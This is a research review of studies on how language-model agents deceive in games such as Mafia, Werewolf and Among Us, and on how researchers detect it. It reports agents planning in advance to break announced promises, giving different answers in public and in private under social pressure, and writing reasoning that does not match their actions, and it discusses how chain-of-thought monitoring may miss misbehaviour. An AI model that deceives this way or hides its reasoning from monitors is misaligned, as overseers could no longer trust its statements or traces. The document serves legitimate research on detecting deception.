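Milkowski and Weninger applied speech-act coding to 1,100 games of text-based Among Us, each with four to eight players. They ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of Impostors. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Each meeting had three rounds of talk followed by a vote. The games produced 34,882 usable utterances, which Google's Gemini model classified by type of speech act.

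Gemini labelled 98% of the utterances as directives. Fact-asserting speech made up 1.7% of Impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'. With this many utterances, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and it plausibly arises because Impostors have more to deny and explain. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that Impostors spoke more defensively when they faced suspicion. However, the fact-asserting share of Impostors' speech before an ejection was 1.2%, which is above the crewmates' share but below the Impostors' overall 1.7%.

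Gemini also labelled forms of deception. Of the utterances counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% withholding, and the remaining 6.0% were missing or unclassifiable. None of the three forms predicted which side won, and neither did the amount of talk. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents used vagueness as a low-risk defence that did little to help them win.

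Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of about 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as agents becoming more evasive under threat. A simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and therefore more utterances of every kind.

The speech-act labels were unstable. When Gemini labelled the full set three times, it gave 40.9% of utterances the same label in all three runs and 58.8% the same label in only two. These figures are hard to reconcile with 98% of utterances being directives. If each run had labelled 98% as directives, at most 6% of utterances could have received a different label in any of the three runs, so at least 94% would have had the same label every time.

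The figures are consistent if the 98% describes majority votes across the three runs. In that case, a single run departed from the majority on about 20% of utterances (58.8% divided by three), far more than the 1.2-point gap between the roles. A human check also casts doubt on the 98%. Two people agreed on 72% of 50 sampled utterances, so for the other 14 at least one of them chose something other than a directive. Errors unrelated to role would tend to obscure a gap between roles rather than create one, so the gap is probably real, though its size is much less certain.

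The deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% of utterances getting the same label in all three runs. Gemini also agreed with human coders on 86% of a 50-utterance sample. But stable labels can still be wrong, and the published scheme has no category for honest speech, only three forms of deception and a category for malformed output. Milkowski and Weninger compare the labels across roles, so crewmates' utterances apparently received them too.

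A crewmate who truthfully says "I didn't really see what happened" would then count as equivocating, like an Impostor who uses the same words to avoid a question. Researchers could often tell the two apart using the game log, which records who was in which room. A better count would include a vague answer only if the speaker had seen something worth reporting.

### What a rare signal is worth

The speech-act result shows that a statistically reliable difference can be nearly useless for identifying Impostors. Suppose two Impostors and five crewmates each speak 1,000 times, and a researcher flags every utterance that asserts a fact.

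| | Utterances | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two Impostors | 2,000 | 34 (1.7%) |
| Five crewmates | 5,000 | 25 (0.5%) |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 34 / (34 + 25), or 58%. Recall, the share of Impostors' utterances that the rule catches, is 34 / 2,000, or 1.7%. An utterance picked at random has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of coming from an Impostor, so a flag doubles that chance. But flags are so rare that the F1 score, a common summary equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.03 out of 1.

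Milkowski and Weninger's games averaged about 32 utterances, of which two Impostors among seven players would produce about nine. If each of those nine has a 1.7% chance of being fact-asserting, the rule would flag at least one of them in about 14% of games (1 − 0.983⁹).

Accuracy, the share of all utterances labelled correctly, would hide this failure. The rule gets 71.6% of the 7,000 utterances right, while a rule that never flags anything gets 71.4%. Precision also depends on the make-up of the game, so a figure from one setup may not hold in another. With one Impostor among seven players, the same speech habits give 17 correct flags and 30 false ones, and precision falls to 36%.

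### Small signals that do exist

Speech acts are a crude measure, and finer ones do find differences between roles. The best evidence comes from *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 5,404 public messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The seer has to report inspections and villagers don't, so comparing everyone on each side would partly measure differences in duties. The paper therefore compares 1,394 messages from ordinary wolves with 1,791 from ordinary villagers, adjusting for message length and for which model wrote each message.

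The word-list score for a category is 100 × (T + P) / n, where n is the number of words in the message, T is the number of words that contain a keyword from the category, and P is the number of occurrences of keywords at least three characters long. A 50-word message whose only keywords are two shorter ones scores 4, because they count toward T but not P.

| Category | Wolves' score minus villagers' score |
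|---|---|
| Aggression | −0.122 |
| Certainty | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 |
| Emotional intensification without the word *tai* | +0.002 |

The wolves used fewer aggressive words than the villagers, so a screen for aggression would, on average, have rated the villagers as more suspicious. The wolves also used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that deceivers sound either overconfident or unsure.

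Cui and colleagues deleted each keyword in turn, repeated the analysis, and found that the emotional difference depended almost entirely on *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence and only weak evidence of the speaker's feelings. Any word-list study should run the same deletion check, which is easy to do.

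Human readers found clearer differences. Three annotators rated 392 messages on scales from 0 to 3 without knowing who wrote them. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher for excessive defensive explanation, 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as reliable or fair, 0.26 higher for talking about themselves and 0.19 higher for emotional emphasis. The first two are close to impression management, which is speech meant to make the speaker look trustworthy, calm or helpful. Researchers who have only public speech to work with should probably score impression management rather than hostility.

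Cui and colleagues also had five language models guess whether a single message came from a wolf or a villager, after reading two labelled examples of each. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2% on a set split evenly between the two roles. This is much more useful than the speech-act rule. If the best model were equally accurate on both roles in a game with two wolves and five villagers, its recall would be 70%. Its precision would be (2 × 0.702) / (2 × 0.702 + 5 × 0.298), or 49%, so about half of the messages it flagged would come from villagers.

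These signals may not carry over to other models. In a supplementary test, word-based classifiers scored 95.9% on the messages they had trained on but 52.7% on messages from other models, where guessing gives about 50%. Another classifier could tell villagers from innocent players with special roles 89.8% of the time. High accuracy can therefore come from a model's style or a role's duties. Cui and colleagues also did not check whether any message was true, so they measured how wolves talk without separating lies from true statements.

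### Are models harder to read than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares deception by models and by people in the game Mafia. Kao and colleagues ran 35 games, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them Mafia. Each agent could choose to write or wait at any moment, as people do in a group chat. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime transcripts, without the roles of eliminated players, and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 of the human games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected. It read each game up to the end of the first day, then the second, and so on.

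| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one Mafia player named | Human games: at least one Mafia player named |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52.27% of 111 | 58.62% of 87 |
| Random guessing | 37.77% | 40.29% |

GPT-4-Turbo named both Mafia players in 8.09% of the model transcripts and 12.64% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

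The samples are too small to support that firmly. The gap in the main measure is 58 of 111 against 51 of 87, or about 6 percentage points. Its standard error would be about 7 points even if the transcripts were independent, and they are not, because each later transcript contains the earlier ones from the same game. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier, and measured against chance the gap shrinks to about 4 points. On day 4 it reverses, although only 17 games lasted that long.

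The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. Model games averaged 269 messages of 110 words, while human games averaged 73 messages of 6 words, so GPT-4-Turbo had to find the Mafia from roughly 29,500 words in a model game and 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that length was not the obstacle, because GPT-4-Turbo did better when it had more days to read. But extra days also add votes and deaths, and GPT-4-Turbo cited both in its explanations. Limiting the models to messages of human length would make the test fairer. It would also help toxicity scoring, since a 110-word message usually exceeds Perspective's 501-character limit.

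A wrong guess doesn't necessarily mean that the Mafia deceived well. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo correctly named River as Mafia but also named Elliot, a bystander. One of its reasons was that Elliot had accused River and voted against him, which is a poor reason to suspect Elliot, since River was Mafia. The mistake reflects GPT-4-Turbo's ability to judge the players at least as much as the Mafia's skill at deception. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are also far behind the models of late 2026.

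The human games contain only weak cues. Ibraheem and colleagues trained classifiers on the daytime messages from 39 games and tested them on five others. In those five games, 39 players spoke, ten of them Mafia. When the researchers marked the ten most suspicious players as Mafia, their two best methods each got five right, while guessing would get between two and three on average. Overall accuracy was 74%, the same as calling every player a bystander.

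In a few games that Ibraheem and colleagues labelled by hand, Mafia players mentioned other players about twice as often as bystanders did (2.00 times per player against 1.06). They also named people for elimination twice as often and never expressed confusion. None of these cues involves rudeness. These cues also flag active innocent players, as in one test game where the top suspect was a bystander who kept accusing others.

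People who are about to betray an ally can sound friendlier than usual. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games of Diplomacy with 145,000 messages. They identified friendships from moves in which one player's army supported another's, and dated each betrayal to the first attack. They matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a similar one that lasted, and used only messages sent while both players still seemed to be friends.

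Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. Words of accusation and suspicion showed no significant difference. In one exchange, Austria answered Germany's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then invaded.

A classifier using such cues was right 57% of the time about whether a season of play came from a friendship that would end in betrayal, against 52% by chance. The gain is small, but the victims had noticed nothing. Betrayers tended to be more polite than their victims over the friendship as a whole, though the evidence for this was weak, and they became less polite just before they attacked. A fixed cut-off for politeness would therefore be unreliable, because greater politeness would suggest betrayal early in the friendship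 but loyalty late in it.

Unlike Mafia, Diplomacy has no secret roles, and most of the talk is between two players. Even so, the human betrayers in Diplomacy and Cui and colleagues' wolves both sounded more pleasant than their comparison groups.

### Whether politeness affects trust

Tone could still matter if it changes how the other players treat the speaker. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven-player Werewolf. The agents first choose a structured move, such as recommending that player 2 vote for player 1, and then put it into words, so the researchers could change the wording without changing the move.

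They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one player's messages rewritten. Some rewrites made the speaker blunt or warm, and others made the vocabulary and sentences simpler or richer. The 4,335 replays included controls with no rewriting. These were essential because the model, deepseek-chat, can answer the same prompt differently each time, and without controls that randomness would have looked like an effect of tone. In the controls, between 14% and 16% of votes changed, and the scores from 1 to 10 that players gave each other for reliability moved by 0.62 points on average.

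Rewriting added at most about 0.01 points to the average movement in reliability scores. No effect on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In an exploratory analysis, consistently warm wording lowered, rather than raised, villagers' trust in the speaker, by a tiny 0.08 points. Bluntness did these agents little harm in this experiment, but it used one model and did not test insults, so an angry outburst might do more.

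Li and colleagues also labelled 1,429 utterances from 30 other games, played without any rewriting, covering five kinds of speech that a player can soften, such as disagreeing or recommending an action. Overall, 88% were bald on-record, meaning direct and unsoftened, and the share was between 86% and 89% for every role. Werewolves used slightly more positive politeness (10%, against 5% to 9% for the other roles), but the roles did not differ detectably in how often they softened their speech. Softening varied more with the kind of speech, from 1% of questions to 18% of recommendations. If one role asks more questions than another, a simple comparison of their politeness could therefore show a difference unrelated to hiding.

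This evidence has a gap for off-record speech, such as Vera's message. The model that assigned the labels found only 1 of 14 off-record remarks in an outside dataset, so it may have missed many hints. Li and colleagues also left off-record speech out of the replays, because rewriting a statement as a hint usually lost its meaning. Their result therefore applies to direct and warm speech, and we don't know whether werewolves insinuate more than villagers do.

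### Why tone misses the plan

One possible cause of a low hostility score is that language models write mildly whatever they are doing. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions and found that the agents were more positive and much less toxic than the human users, even when they had personas built from data on real users. Tone is also hard to adjust. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), emotional tone remained the clearest difference between human and AI replies after the researchers tuned the models to sound human.

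Developers train chat models to be helpful and safe, which probably explains much of this mildness, though neither study isolates the cause. The mildness is also only a default, and it can change with the input. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated social media users. Without example posts, they wrote few toxic replies, while about 5% of the real users' comments were toxic. When Gemini models were given the users' posts, their replies clustered around the most toxic of those posts. A researcher who finds no hostility in a game should therefore run the same model on a neutral task. If the scores are equally low there, the researcher can learn little from them about whether the agent was hiding anything.

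Politeness scores failed to separate the roles in Li and colleagues' Werewolf games because all the agents were equally blunt, so mildness doesn't fully explain the result. In Among Us, directives were similarly common on both sides, making up 98.1% of Impostors' speech and 99.3% of crewmates'. When both sides speak this similarly, a more sensitive politeness classifier won't help much. Comparing the roles within one kind of speech, such as accusations, at least removes the differences that come from their duties.

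The game may also punish open hostility, much as the rules of *MafiaPersona* punish speech that reveals an agent's assigned traits. This would explain pleasant public speech only if agents have hostile things to say and hold them back. Games with a private night chat can test this, because the Mafia has no innocent players to reassure there. If its members are harsh at night and pleasant by day, the penalty is a good explanation, but if they are equally pleasant in both, the model's default style is more likely. Li and colleagues' replays suggest that the penalty for bluntness alone is small, at least among copies of one model.

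Even without all of these obstacles, researchers would still be measuring how a player speaks when they want to know what the player intends. For example, even a perfect toxicity score would not have shown whom the heiress in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower game meant to harm, because she was harshest towards a teammate.

Classifiers trained on overt manipulation can similarly miss covert manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave AI assistants a hidden objective in conversations with customers. Some instructions told the assistant to keep the objective secret, for example by writing as a caring friend would. A detector that read only the replies scored 61.2% on covert replies after training on overt ones, where 50% is chance, and 95.5% after training on covert ones. The wording of the covert replies therefore contained usable evidence, but training on overt replies had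 taught the detector the wrong cues.

That success may not extend far beyond the training examples. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), text classifiers for hidden intentions had F1 scores below 0.15 for several categories when the intention appeared in an unfamiliar context. They also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. A detector for Mafia would need examples from many kinds of game, labeled with what each speaker was trying to do. Those labels can't come from the public transcript, so they require some other record of the agent's plan.

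## Recording private reasoning and testing how far to trust it

An agent's private reasoning is the most direct record of its plan. A few lines of Vera's reasoning were enough to show that she wanted Iris voted out. Real records are less dependable because a model produces its private text in response to a prompt, just as it produces its public messages. How a researcher asks for that text can change what the model writes and how it plays afterwards.

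### Five kinds of record

| Record | How researchers obtain it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought field | The agent writes its thoughts and its message in one reply | The request may produce a plan the agent would not otherwise have made, and thoughts written after the message may only justify it |
| Separate call | A separate request asks the model for its plan or for an explanation | The answer may have little to do with what the agent says in the game |
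| Built-in reasoning trace | A reasoning model writes it before replying | The provider may shorten, filter or withhold it |
| Off-the-record channel | The agent answers the same question in public and in confidence | The promise of confidence is itself a cue about what to write |
| Question to a copy | The researcher puts a question to a copy of the agent's prompt and history | The wording can steer the answer, and the answer can change when the question is repeated |

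Language models write from beginning to end, so the text in a thought field can shape a message only if it comes before the message. In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia, the message comes first and any reasoning follows, so a plan found in the reasoning could be an explanation that the model made up after writing the message. In *Game Arena*, agents see their own earlier reasoning on later turns, so the same agent might play differently without a thought field.

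Collecting an agent's private reasoning in a separate call keeps it out of the public chat, which avoids the leaks that Bauer found in Secret Hitler. *MafiaPersona* collects its hidden traces this way. The researcher then has to decide whether to show the agent this reasoning before it speaks. An agent that sees its plan may follow it partly because it is in the prompt, but if the agent doesn't see the plan, what it says may differ from the plan by chance.

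Built-in traces need no extra request, but researchers often can't see them in full. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main providers offered as of May 2026. Anthropic could return either the full text of a model's reasoning or a summary written by a model, though some of its newest models returned neither by default. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens (the small units of text that models process), but not the full reasoning.

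A summary could turn "I'll make them doubt Iris" into "considers how to direct suspicion", which a scorer looking for hostile plans might miss, so the display setting is worth saving with every trace. The token count is also useful, because a count far larger than that of the returned text means most of the reasoning is missing. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can save the whole trace.

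### Questioning a copy of the agent

MafiaScope, the Mafia testbed that Karpov first described in July 2026, is a good model for collecting elicited beliefs, which are an agent's answers to questions the experimenter asks it privately during the game. Its designers call these questions probes, but they have nothing to do with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The procedure runs as follows:

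1. An agent posts a public message, and the engine records the game, the round and the message's number.
2. For each living agent, the engine builds a new request from that agent's instructions and the conversation it has seen.
3. The engine adds a question in a fixed format. It may ask the agent to guess each player's role and give its confidence, rank the others by suspicion, predict who suspects it, or state its next action and target.
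4. The engine stores the question and the answer in a separate log, keeping the raw text as well as the values it extracts.
5. The original game continues from a history that contains neither the question nor the answer.
6. A program compares the role guesses with the true roles, and the predictions about other players with those players' own answers.

Researchers can question agents after every message, at the end of a round or only on an agent's own turn. Asking after every message is expensive because, with about six living agents and 18 messages, each question adds roughly 100 requests to a game. Researchers can also include an agent's earlier answers in later questions, but Karpov and colleagues warn that the agent may then stick to what it said before.

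To find moments worth reading, the software measures how much the group's suspicion shifts after a message. It calculates the share of "most suspicious" answers naming each player before and after the message, adds up the absolute changes, and halves the total. In one game with six survivors, three agents ranked Alex most suspicious, two ranked Gray and one ranked Casey. After a message from Logan, four ranked Gray most suspicious and two ranked Logan. The changes for Alex, Gray, Casey and Logan are 3, 2, 1 and 2 answers out of 6, so the score is 8/6 divided by 2, or 0.67.

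Logan and the next speaker, Finley, were the two Mafia players, and both criticised how Gray had interpreted the first night. After Finley spoke, five agents ranked Gray first, and the group voted Gray out. The private answers show when the others became suspicious, which the vote alone would not.

They also show that one agent can give inconsistent answers. Bailey moved Gray to the top of its suspicion ranking but still labelled Gray a villager, and its confidence in that label fell only from 80 to 75. Bailey then voted for Gray. Gray privately labelled Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager, then voted for Bailey. A researcher who had asked only one question would have recorded a clear belief in each case.

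The Mafia's suspicion rankings are particularly hard to interpret because the Mafia already know everyone's side. If a copy of Vera ranked Iris as the most suspicious player, this could mean that Iris looks guilty to the others or that Vera wants her to look guilty. Asking about Vera's next action and target would measure hostile intent more directly. Karpov and colleagues caution that the Mafia's answers may be strategic. Three of their four main case-study findings cover only the other players, so they have tested MafiaScope more thoroughly on the town's beliefs than on the Mafia's plans.

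### Checking the instrument

To check that the private questions had not appeared in the game, the researchers first searched 113,794 messages in the saved contexts of 471 games for signs of them and found none.

They then played 240 games with the same model and settings, half of them with questions. The Mafia won 84 of the 120 games with questions and 89 of the 120 without, a difference that would often arise by chance (p = .565). The median game length was three rounds and 18 messages in both groups. The result doesn't rule out an effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in the Mafia's win rate runs from a 15-point drop to a 7-point rise. The stronger reason to expect no effect is that the acting agents never see the questions. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the software works as intended.

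In a third, less reassuring check, the researchers asked the same agent for its suspicion ranking five times at each of nine saved points. This gave ten pairs of answers per point, and in 42 of the 90 pairs (46.7%) the two answers named different top suspects.

| Phase of the game | Saved points | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
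| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the introductions, when the agents must name somebody with almost no evidence. The answers did not vary at the discussion and voting points, but there were only three such points. The night answers varied about as much as a 3–2 split between two players, in which six of the ten pairs of answers disagree. Asking only once in such a phase could easily record a "belief" that the agent would not repeat if asked again. Researchers should repeat at least a sample of questions in every phase and let agents answer "unknown".

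A repeatable answer may also be unrelated to what the agent does. In 30 games with a DeepSeek model, the answers did help predict votes. Non-Mafia agents voted for the top suspect they had named just before the vote 176 times out of 204 (86%), compared with 23.5% for random choice. But the agents were overconfident in their role guesses, which were right only 61.4% of the time despite an average stated confidence of 89.6%.

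### What agents write off the record

MafiaScope prompts agents for information they have no reason to announce. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the same opinion in public and in confidence to see whether the audience changed the answer.

Two copies of a model discussed a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. On each turn, an agent filled in a survey and wrote a statement off the record, then did both again in public. Only the public statement entered the conversation, so neither agent saw an off-the-record answer again. The prompts did not tell the agents to agree, persuade or win.

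In some runs, the researchers added a reason for the first agent to side with the second, such as a past favour or a future decision that the second agent would make. Other runs had no added context, or context that strengthened the agents' original positions. The study covered ten models and 750 conversations of five rounds each.

| Added context | First agent's public and private decisions differ | Second agent's differ |
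|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Supports the agents' original positions | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Rewards the first agent for agreeing | 39.9% | 0.6% |

The two comparison conditions make this result fairly convincing. Differences between the channels were rare when the first agent had no reason to hide disagreement, so random variation can't explain the 39.9%, and extra context alone can't either. In one off-the-record answer about the promotion, the agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the evidence insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern latent objective emergence, in which agents organise their answers around a social concern that nobody gave them as a goal.

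When the prompt included a past favour, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and off-the-record decisions differed on 92% of turns, and Claude Opus 4.6's on 9%. When the pressure came from a future benefit, GPT-5.4 agreed with the other agent on every turn in public but in only a third of its off-the-record answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 36% of turns in public and 27% off the record. Its two channels were close mainly because it usually kept disagreeing in public, but an agent that gave in completely in both channels would also show a small difference.

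The study shows that the audience affects what agents write, but it does not show which version is closer to the process that produced the decision. The researchers do not treat the confidential answer as the agent's real belief. A model's training data includes many stories in which people say what they "really" think in private, so a request for confidential remarks may lead it to write that kind of scene.

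It also involved no secret roles. A Mafia agent may have reason to doubt that a confidential answer will stay confidential, and could keep up its cover story in both channels. In Mafia, researchers can get a baseline by asking villagers, who have less to hide, the same questions and measuring the gap between their two answers.

### Deviations that agents had already planned

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether agents that break their word do so intentionally. Both use games with fixed payoffs instead of secret roles, which makes it easy to compare what an agent announced with what it did.

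In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, the agents plan privately, make public announcements in turn, and then choose their final actions in private. Afterwards they see what everyone did and rate how far they trust each player.

The Diner's Dilemma, one of the six games, shows why an agent might mislead the others. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains 5 − 2 = 3. If one orders the expensive dish, the bill rises to 16 and each share to 3.2, so that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8. An agent therefore profits by persuading the others to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one itself.

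The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already named an action different from the one it went on to announce. They calculate the premeditation rate as:

premeditated broken announcements / all broken announcements

The measure compares recorded actions, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording. However, the paper's formula and text can conflict in games where agents choose a number from 0 to 5. If an agent plans 5, announces 2 and plays 3, the formula counts this as premeditated, but the text excludes it because the plan did not predict the action. This conflict can't arise when there are only two possible actions.

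| Game and model | Agent-rounds with a broken announcement | Share of these already in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 97% | almost 100% |
| El Farol Bar, Llama-4-Maverick | 99% | 100% |
| Fishing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 89% |
| Fishing, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 54% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 44% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 29% | 4.5% |
| Weakest Link, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | none to plan |

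Across the 18 combinations in which all five agents used the same model, the agents had already planned to break about 79% of the announcements they broke. The rate exceeded 90% in the combinations where agents broke their announcements most often. But it was below half in four combinations, so agents can also change their plans after hearing the others.

A planned deviation isn't always hostile. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, compared with 2 for honest diners who all order the expensive dish. These agents had strategic intent by the paper's measure, but their deviations left the others better off.

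The opposite also happened when Claude and GPT agents played together. In the first round, they usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their payoffs had not changed. A measure of the gap between speech and plan would have shown a large improvement, although the agents still chose the dish that raised everyone else's bill.

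### Broken promises with no sign of awareness

The earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on one-round versions of the same six games. The researchers assigned each agent's announcement, told the agent in the prompt what it and the others had announced, and then asked for its actual choice.

The study defines a lie without reference to belief or intention. If pᵢ is the action agent i announced and aᵢ the action it took, agent i lies whenever aᵢ ≠ pᵢ. To classify the lie, the researchers assume that everyone else keeps their word and calculate the change in the agent's payoff:

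Δᵢ = uᵢ(aᵢ, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(p)

Here p is the full set of announcements, p₋ᵢ is the other agents' announcements, and uᵢ is agent i's payoff. They also check whether the lie makes the group better or worse off.

| | Agent gains | Agent does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Group better off | Win-win | Altruistic |
| Group unaffected | Win-win | Sabotaging |
| Group worse off | Selfish | Sabotaging |

One fishing game from the paper shows how these labels work. Three agents share a lake, and each may catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. According to the prompt, the agent has announced a catch of 2 and the other two have announced 4 each.

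| Agent's catch | Total | Lake | Agent's payoff | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Survives | 0 | Altruistic lie |
| 1 | 9 | Survives | 1 | Win-win lie |
| 2 | 10 | Collapses | 0 | Promise kept |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 | No category, as nothing changes |

The win-win "lie" saves the lake, whereas keeping the promise would ruin everyone. A high rate of lying in this sense therefore doesn't measure hostility. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities for a win-win lie and 38.4% of those for a selfish one. (The formal rule would classify the last row as sabotaging, but the worked example leaves it unclassified.)

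On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored each for awareness. The shares below combine all nine models.

| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | A mention of the announcement, but not of departing from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | The departure, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
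| 4 | Explicit words such as "lie", "betray" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Privacy, the chance that others will deviate, or game theory | 11.5% |

The researchers conclude that models usually broke promises without expressing awareness of it in their reasoning text. If scores 1 and 2 count as unaware, this is true of only 54% of the combined cases. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, account for many of these, and without them the share falls to 42%. Only four of the nine models are above half. Qwen3-235B acknowledged in some form that it was departing from its promise in 79% of its cases.

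### Why the two results differ

The assigned announcements probably matter most. An agent can't plan to deceive with an announcement it did not choose, so the design of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* rules out premeditation. The agent may also treat the announcement as irrelevant background.

A benchmark supports this explanation. Suppose a player looks only at the others' announcements and ignores its own. Because the researchers paired every possible announcement with each situation, that player would break half of its promises in a game with two options and five-sixths in a game with six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so its average rate of broken promises would be (50% + 83.3%) / 2, or 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's average was also 66.7%, and its reasoning did not mention the announcement in 83% of the scored cases. Its behavior therefore matched that of a player ignoring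 its own announcement rather than one concealing a plan.

Asking for a plan probably contributes as well. In *When Agents Lie*, the agent must plan separately what it will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. Later prompts include the agent's plan, which may encourage it to follow through. But prompting can't be the whole explanation, because agents received the same prompts in every game and their behavior varied enormously between games. In Weakest Link, which rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, Claude Opus 4.6's plans, announcements and actions matched in all 1,000 of its agent-rounds.

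The judge affects how large the gap is more than whether it exists. *When Agents Lie* counts deception as premeditated if the agent plans to order one dish and announce another, whatever words it uses. The other study scores an agent above 2 only if it acknowledges that it is departing from its announcement. GPT-5.1 was the only judge, and some providers filtered the reasoning it read. The prompt also asked for only "brief reasoning", which leaves agents little room to discuss a promise.

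The awareness scale also combines several qualities. The researchers give a 5 to one agent that caught fewer fish than it had announced because it didn't trust the others' totals. This shows caution about other players rather than awareness of deceiving them.

The studies also used different models and numbers of rounds, so a direct test is needed. Researchers could run the same models through four versions of each game, with chosen or assigned announcements and with or without a request for a plan, and apply the same awareness scale to all four. A fifth version should collect the plan but hide it from the agent afterwards. If agents still followed their plans, the plans would be much better evidence of intent.

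Until someone does this, the two results are compatible. Agents that choose both their words and their actions often write down in advance that their actions will differ from their words, while agents that receive an announcement from the researchers often ignore it without comment.

### How much a trace can prove

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the agent's action. Researchers can't observe that process directly, but some traces are clearly inaccurate. In one game with assigned announcements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had assigned that announcement, so the model invented the strategy behind it. In another such game, Qwen3-30B reasoned that catching more than 0 would break its promise and concluded that 0 was best, but its recorded catch was 5.

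Despite these examples, a written plan is usually informative. In the same-model groups of *When Agents Lie*, agents whose plan differed from their announcement went on to break the announcement about 90% of the time, though the rate was only about 7% for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A plan is most convincing when the agent wrote it before acting, named a target and then followed it. An explanation written after the action deserves less trust.

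Another problem is that a model may not write down all of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's written reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. This problem may well grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several features that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are getting weaker. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predicted text better were also better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and the researchers expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable.

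Unwritten reasoning weakens clean traces as evidence more than hostile ones. Suppose, for example, that agents have a hostile plan on 40 of 100 turns, and that the trace wrongly suggests one on 5% of the other 60. That gives 3 false alarms.

| | Traces reveal 60% of plans | Traces reveal 20% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a plan and a hostile trace | 24 | 8 |
| Turns with a plan and a clean trace | 16 | 32 |
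| Chance of a plan if the trace is hostile | 24 of 27 (89%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Chance of a plan if the trace is clean | 16 of 73 (22%) | 32 of 89 (36%) |

With the less revealing model, a hostile trace still raises the chance of a plan from 40% to 73%. A clean trace lowers it only to 36%, so it is almost no evidence against a plan.

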